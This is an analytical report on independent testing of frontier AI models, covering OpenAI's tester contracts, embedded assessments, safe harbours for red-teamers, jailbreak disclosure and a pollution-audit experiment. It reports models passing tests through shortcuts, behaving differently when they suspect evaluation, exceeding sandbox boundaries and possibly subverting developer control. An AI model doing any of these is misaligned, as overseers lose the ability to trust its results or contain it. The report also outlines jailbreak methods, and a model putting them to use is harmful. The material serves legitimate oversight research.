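Suppose an evaluator discovers that an AI company's system for monitoring its internal agents recorded nothing for ten days. An evaluator with a bank supervisor's powers could demand an explanation under oath and set a deadline for fixing the system. METR could ask for an explanation and tell the company's managers, but the managers would decide what to do. METR's main remaining option would be to tell the public.

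Bank supervisors, by contrast, keep their examination reports and ratings confidential, and banks generally may not reveal them either. Supervision can still work because authorities can act on findings the public never sees. METR depends on publication for nearly all of its influence, so redactions weaken it much more than secrecy weakens a bank supervisor.

Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. An evaluator who is willing to criticise a company in public may sometimes achieve more than an official who hesitates to use strong powers in private.

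The European Commission is the closest match to a bank supervisor in AI because it can inspect models and fine providers. But its experts don't work inside the company all year and have no right to publish. A legislature could combine the two approaches by giving embedded evaluators a legal right to stay and letting a public authority decide which redactions are justified.

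## OpenAI's terms for outside testers

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced two months later give evaluators much less, but are still better for them than the contracts OpenAI was using in 2025, parts of which it has published.

### Three kinds of outside assessment

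OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways of using outsiders, which OpenAI calls independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing.

In an independent evaluation, an outside group uses its own methods to judge a dangerous ability or behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or help with cyberattacks. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own results and, where needed, agreed not to keep the data from their tests. Groups working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model with and without its safeguards, and several others could read its written reasoning.

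In a methodology review, outsiders check OpenAI's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker could fine-tune such a model for harmful work, so OpenAI did this itself first to see how dangerous the model could become. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and results, and changed the experiment in response to their advice. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

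In expert probing, specialists try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model. For GPT-5, biologists and other experts scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI doesn't count this as red teaming, a term it uses here only for attacks on particular safeguards.

Outsiders control the method only in an independent evaluation. A methodology reviewer can spot a flaw in OpenAI's experiment but has to work with the data OpenAI collected. Experts who invent scenarios still answer through a survey whose questions OpenAI presumably writes.

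### What a tester could publish in 2025

All of OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay each of them, in money or free use of its models, and payment never depends on the results. Some decline it.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published give it a great deal of control over what testers publish. A tester may use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but only if it reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer. Even an accuracy check can be a problem, because OpenAI and a tester may honestly disagree about whether a finding is accurate, and the clause lets OpenAI decide.

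The terms also define confidential information to include any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the tester wants to publish, along with the model's outputs and the tester's own work on it. Each version or snapshot counts separately. If a tester finds that an early version of a model hides its mistakes from users, and OpenAI retrains the model before release, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to disclose it, because the early version was never released. The same would apply to tests of a helpful-only model that OpenAI keeps to itself. A tester may therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish the results that required special access.

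The terms of the agreement are confidential too. On a plain reading, if OpenAI had blocked a tester's report, the tester couldn't have shown anyone the clause that allowed OpenAI to do so. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the clause.

Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. Most confidentiality obligations end after two years, except those covering trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model without prior approval.

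METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular all published reports after OpenAI's review, so the contracts didn't prevent testers from publishing. But AEF-1, which came out two weeks after these excerpts, requires the evaluator to control how it presents its results. A tester who needed written approval for every publication would have had trouble meeting that requirement.

### What the playbook asks testers to disclose

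In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, OpenAI asks testers to explain how they got their results.

Suppose a tester reports that a model failed 80% of a set of hacking tasks. The model may be bad at hacking, or it may have refused the tasks, run out of time, or lacked a tool that any real attacker would have. Some tasks may have been impossible because files were missing. The tester might also have used an early version that was weaker than the one on sale. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the 80% failure rate is reassuring.

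Test results depend heavily on the harness, OpenAI's term for the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed its earlier work so that the important parts stayed available. Results also depend on the token budget. When UK AISI raised it from 10 million to 100 million tokens for a cyber test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. Such a score is a lower bound, and OpenAI wants it reported as one.

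Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some of the tests by exploiting shortcuts, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. To see whether the model would fail on purpose, Apollo led it to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these trials its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control trials. The good result may therefore show only how GPT-5.5 behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

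The right test set-up depends on the claim being tested. To find the most a model can do, testers should use the best tools and methods a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should give both the same tasks, budget and scoring. To test a safeguard, they should attack it as a realistic opponent would. UK AISI's red teamers found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that applied it automatically over long exchanges. A tester who tried only simple prompts might have concluded that the same safeguards worked. OpenAI adds that an unrealistically large budget can make a weakness look worse than it is. That is fair, but a company will be quicker to notice when a test overstates a weakness than when it understates one.

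OpenAI wants reports to describe the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results. It also asks anyone testing its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, which seems reasonable as long as they can also use other tools.

Following this advice would improve many published evaluations. But the list omits who paid for the test and what the company removed from the report, and the playbook asks testers to provide the listed details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI could therefore recommend a disclosure in its playbook and forbid it in a contract. The playbook also does not settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Most of the work OpenAI commissioned six months later was about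 misalignment.

### The principles of September 2026

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessment, with four areas of work and seven principles. Lama Ahmad, the lead author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red teaming, wrote the document.

OpenAI's terms for outside testers rest on two definitions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety claim is a specific statement about a model's safety that can be tested with evidence, including the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks, and states the assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risks.

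One area of work is independent assessment of safety cases, from training through public release. For instance, OpenAI might argue that it can safely train a new model because the model has no internet access and a monitor reads its reasoning. An assessor could test whether the monitor catches bad behaviour, check whether staff kept the model offline, and examine whether training rewarded the model for deceiving the monitor. OpenAI expects to divide this work among several assessors by expertise.

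This goes further than the EU Code or the Illinois audit, because someone assessing a safety case should ask both whether the company's rules are adequate and whether staff followed them.

Assessors would also use grey-box access to test whether safeguards against misuse withstand jailbreaks and stop a model from giving dangerous help in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how agents handle access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions. It has good reason to be careful with these agent tests. In August, it disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in cyber tests by two outside partners (OpenAI, 2026).

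OpenAI's principles give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish, and let companies request redactions. A delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which criminals could use the same day. It makes less sense for a finding that training rewards deception, because outsiders can't exploit that and the delay mainly spares the company embarrassment. A time limit like the EU Code's would make OpenAI's principle easier to accept.

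### The four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each group has its own subject to assess and its own access.

| Assessor | Subject | Scope and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems and some researchers |
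| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Researchers on site, who analyse the internals of models with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |

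Of the outside testers, METR has the most freedom within its subject. OpenAI chose the reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), but METR can set its own priorities and design experiments within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as independent assessment. It will publish some results, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward to assess a possible future buyer. Anthropic,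 OpenAI's main rival, has also invested in Goodfire. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, whether or not outsiders should treat Goodfire as a check on the company.

Payment terms also differ between testers. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. METR takes no payment either. Apollo usually takes payment, so OpenAI is probably paying it. Apollo also tests OpenAI's models before release and does joint research with the company. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 for deception, scheming and sabotage. If Apollo lost OpenAI's goodwill, it could therefore lose this other work as well as a fee.

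OpenAI chose all four organisations and must also approve each member of staff whom Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The security check is easy to justify, but the conflict-of-interest check is less so, because the company under assessment is likely to worry more about a past critic than about a friend of its staff. However, OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

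### What OpenAI may keep from the public

Under its agreement, Transluce has editorial control of its report but must show it to OpenAI before publication. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is very broad because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

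Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Suppose that model deceives its users in 8% of tests and the released models do so in 1%. Transluce could publish only the reassuring 1% figure, while OpenAI's staff worked with the more deceptive model. This is the most worrying term in the agreement, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about internal models.

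All findings go unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. These arrangements should prevent a manager from hiding a bad result. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so showing it the findings can't replace showing them to the public or a regulator.

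Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages models to subvert control and another on evaluations, internal use and the chances of detection. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

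The word "request" understates OpenAI's power. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information, and Transluce would not need a right to appeal if it could refuse a request. OpenAI probably decides what counts as confidential, subject to the committee's view.

### Apollo's complaint about its access

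Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. Its pilot at OpenAI follows this design. Apollo is to examine four claims:

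- training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control
- strong tests don't bring out such behaviour
- models haven't attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and researchers at the safety group Nightingale fear that a definitive result won't be possible (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

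If Meinke is right, the fear seems justified. Records from part of one training run could help with the first claim, but they can hardly show what several models did while OpenAI's staff used them. A finding of "no subversion" would then cover only a small part of what most readers would assume.

Outsiders can't yet tell whose account of the scope is correct. They know about the disagreement because Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". Under the 2025 clause that made the agreement itself confidential, Apollo might have had to finish the work first and negotiate over every sentence about its access. Transluce has a similar right and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

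### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, six weeks before OpenAI announced the four agreements, news broke that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak, however, said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job.

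The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story to The Information about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and say the story harmed their own work. Their accounts of the individual cases differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its policies while the Hugging Face investigation was going on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
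- Balesni was working with people outside OpenAI on a commitment by several companies to keep models' reasoning monitorable. He says senior staff supported this, and that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to end this access, which it failed to do, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

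Wang's case, as she tells it, is unrelated to outside testers. The other two cases concern how freely an employee may talk to outsiders when the rules are unclear. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and it may have evidence it can't publish without revealing more of them. The researchers may also have done what their managers expected until the company changed its mind. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

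Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in is a partial exception, but it required OpenAI's cooperation.

### Why testers need employees who can talk

An outside tester can only request documents it knows about. For example, METR might study a training run and find nothing unusual in the monitoring records, while an engineer who worked on the run remembers that the monitor was off for two days for repairs and that the model's scores jumped during those days. If the engineer mentions this over lunch, METR knows which records to request. If the engineer keeps quiet for fear of being the next person to lose a job, METR may report that it found no problem.

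Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She believes only two of the four assessors can really talk to staff, and says none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone outside a list of pre-approved employees approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

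A company has some reason to want a list, since staff can reveal trade secrets by accident and the assessors need to know who understands which system. But an employee with bad news about a manager's project is unlikely to volunteer to talk if the company hears about the conversation first. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for candid and private conversations with staff for much the same reason.

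Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. This protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes. However, asking OpenAI to confirm a remark may reveal who made it, especially if few people knew the information. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason to answer but does little to protect the employee.

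The dismissals make all of this harder, even if OpenAI was right about every one. Employees who don't know which conversations led to a dismissal may avoid talking to outside safety groups at all. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with these groups. A list of approved employees partly meets that request, because the people on it know they may talk to Apollo, but the engineer who remembers the two missing days may not be on it.

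## Researchers whom the company has not invited

The four groups working inside OpenAI have access agreements, so they can argue with the company about documents and staff. Most people who test AI models have no agreement beyond the terms every customer accepts. They are academics, journalists, security researchers and hobbyists, and they usually test released models through an ordinary account. The company doesn't choose them, pay them or edit what they write, but it can end their work by closing the account.

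### Bans and lawsuits

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Popular systems' terms of service generally forbade users from bypassing a model's safeguards or making it produce harmful material, which red teamers try to do. The researchers knew of people who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect those people, so it is hard to judge how common such bans were.

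In one public case, an artist showed that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when the company also blocks the old credit card and email address. An academic may lose more, because other projects often depend on the same account. Colleagues told Longpre and his co-authors informally that some researchers chose milder subjects to avoid trouble.

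Automated enforcement makes mistakes more likely. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that hobbyists who used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to rework the software on their own devices ran into safety blocks. OpenAI banned one of them, who had been working on Samsung televisions, for "cyber abuse". An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. The hobbyists weren't testing the models, but a filter that wrongly blocks work on a television is also likely to block red teamers, whose requests look harmful on purpose. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), and appeals to a human are hard to provide at that scale.

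Two American laws add a risk of being sued. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond what the owner authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks that protect copyrighted works. It isn't clear how far either law applies to someone who merely tricks a model with a prompt. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

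### What the safe-harbour proposal asked for

A safe harbour protects researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and his co-authors asked companies for two kinds.

The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company would try not to penalise researchers, give them a transparent way to appeal, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It also couldn't restrict research because it was against the company's interests.

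For their part, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid harming users and stop testing if they came across other people's private data.

At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counts as good faith, so a company embarrassed by a finding could declare that the researcher had acted in bad faith. The proposal would take that power away from the companies.

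Companies reasonably object that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, protection depends on conduct, so someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would lose protection. That works for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but a company has to decide at once what to do about a suspicious account. Longpre and his co-authors therefore suggested that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A hobbyist with no institution would still have to rely on the appeals process.

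No company can promise immunity from criminal law. In some places, generating some kinds of images is a crime even when it is done to test a safeguard, so only governments can protect that testing.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it was still somewhat unclear what these terms covered.

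The closest thing to an industry-wide safe harbour came in January 2026, when HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. They also agree to support researchers whom third parties sue over authorised work. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but adoption is voluntary, and researchers aren't protected when they test the systems of a company that hasn't adopted it.

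Other companies have written their own rules. Anthropic's disclosure policy accepts researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes. The policy also requires researchers to do no more than is needed to prove that a flaw exists. In November 2026 Anthropic added a verification programme for cyber research that could serve either attack or defence, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Verification could spare genuine researchers some mistaken blocks, but Anthropic decides whom to verify. By contrast, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the social network X would explicitly forbid jailbreaking in its terms from January 2026.

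American law has changed less. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the computer-fraud law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Researchers also asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias in AI systems. The Office acknowledged the gap but didn't grant the exemption, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Someone who breaks a hiring tool's encryption may therefore be legally protected if they are testing whether it leaks data, but probably not if they are testing whether it discriminates. In Europe, the Code's Measure 3.5 bans retaliation only against evaluators the company has accepted.

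### Reporting flaws as software researchers do

In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and both publish after an agreed delay. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, gives the maker time to protect users, and the deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report. Shared catalogues give each flaw a number, and a common scale rates how serious it is.

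AI had no routine like software's for reporting flaws when researchers and companies met at a workshop in October 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that he would write a paper and put it online. He didn't know whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies had built into their products. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework for "coordinated flaw disclosures", which adds a process for settling disputes over whether something is a flaw. Software has less need for this process, because most people agree that a program shouldn't leak passwords but may disagree about whether a model's answer is biased.

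In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They made three proposals:

- Researchers would use a standard report form and follow shared rules of engagement, so that companies could reproduce and sort reports more easily.
- Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, with a legal safe harbour for the people reporting them.
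- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it affects.

The last proposal matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A researcher who reports it to only one developer leaves the others exposed, and may increase their risk by publishing the jailbreak once that developer has a fix.

The comparison with software has limits. A model may fail on one attempt in 20, so the company may try to reproduce the failure and not see it. Developers also often can't remove a flaw from a model as cleanly as they can correct a line of code.

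### The Fable 5 report

A case from June 2026 shows how hard it can be to fix a problem that researchers report. These researchers worked at Amazon, a partner of Anthropic, so they were hardly uninvited, but Anthropic has described in unusual detail what happened to their report.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found that the model refused to review code for security problems but did much the same work when they presented it as ordinary repair. The model identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

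On 12 June, after the report reached the US government, officials barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and argued that such a narrow jailbreak didn't justify a recall.

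Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said she wasn't being paid for her opinion. Willison (2026) quotes her conclusion that this was "the model working as intended". Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, so Moussouris's agreement is useful.

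The company still built a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Moussouris had argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code, and the extra false alarms suggest she was at least partly right.

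The dispute lasted 18 days partly because there was no common scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. Because a company has reason to give its own flaws low scores, the scale would be more convincing if outsiders scored them too. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme where other researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

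### Bounties and Microsoft's alliance

A bounty gives an outsider permission to test and sometimes money, but the company decides which findings qualify. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks but accepts, for example, attacks in which hidden text takes control of a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time.

OpenAI handles some jailbreaks through private bounties instead. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first vetted tester to find a single prompt that would make the model answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications in the April programme, and OpenAI still requires participants to sign one. Secrecy makes sense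 for a prompt that makes a model give dangerous biological information, but the April terms also covered the fact that a tester had succeeded, which the public could safely know.

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no required results. The University of Washington and NYU each received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026) in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*. The alliance also includes a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's own red teaming when it needs their expertise.

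| | Who sets the scope | Who is paid | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited research | The researcher | Nobody, by the company | The researcher, at some legal risk |
| OpenAI's bio bounty | OpenAI | Testers who succeed, sometimes only partly | Testers, only if OpenAI agrees |
| Microsoft's gifts | The lab | The lab, whatever it finds | The lab |
| Microsoft's specialist network | Microsoft | Not announced | Not announced |

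Of the company funding described here, the gifts leave the labs the most freedom, although a lab that hopes for another gift has some reason to soften its criticism of the donor. The gifts are also small. If all 18 labs received $25,000, the total would be $450,000. Microsoft's bug bounties, which also cover ordinary software, paid out more than $20 million in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. A gift also doesn't give a lab deeper access to any model.

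### What uninvited testers can find

Outsiders are well placed to find failures in ordinary use. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether released models would argue for things like joining an extremist group. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, without a jailbreak. The researchers could also publish a direct comparison between companies, which METR avoided in its pilot to protect its relationships with the companies.

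Outside researchers also help because they are numerous and varied. They have shown that safeguards can fail in languages with little training text, and Microsoft concedes that no internal team can fully replicate such linguistic and regional knowledge. For example, a nurse in rural India might notice that a chatbot gives safe advice about a medicine in English but dangerous advice in her own language, a problem that a company in California might never think to check for.

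Uninvited testers are much worse at measuring what a model could do without its safeguards, because they have no helpful-only version. If a university biologist sends a model 200 dangerous questions and it refuses them all, she has learned little about what it can do. The company may also change the model halfway through her study. Models that anyone can download avoid some of these problems, because she can run them on her own computer without risking the loss of an account. That is one reason early research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, but results from those don't show what a closed model can do. She also can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

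## What auditing in other fields shows about who pays and who chooses

AI companies choose most of the outsiders who test their unreleased models, and pay many of them. It is hard to tell from AI alone whether this distorts what testers report, because there are few tests to compare and nobody knows what the testers should have found. Pollution auditors, accountants and credit raters have worked under similar arrangements for much longer, and economists have run a randomised experiment on pollution auditing.

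### The old audit system in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered environmental audits because government inspections weren't controlling pollution. Every year, each plant had to hire a private audit firm, which visited three times to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

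The system had reasonable safeguards on paper, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

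### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
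- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from about $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

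### False reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a mixture of fine dust and droplets. In the rechecks, 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 19% in the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit and the rechecks found only 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system. Similarly, choosing an AI tester with a good reputation doesn't remove the need for good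 terms on who selects and pays the tester.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% cut in air and water pollutants combined. But the published paper found a clear fall only in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance.

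The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, since plants just above the limit risked little from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

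Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost an extra $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

### Which changes mattered

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the payment pool or the rechecks. In particular, it doesn't show that changing who pays would help if plants still chose their auditors.

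There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. The bonus probably helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent recheck, which suggests that rechecks have some effect even when plants choose and pay their auditors.

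Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors would have a reason to invent the numbers. This argument about incentives is convincing, but it is not a result of the experiment.

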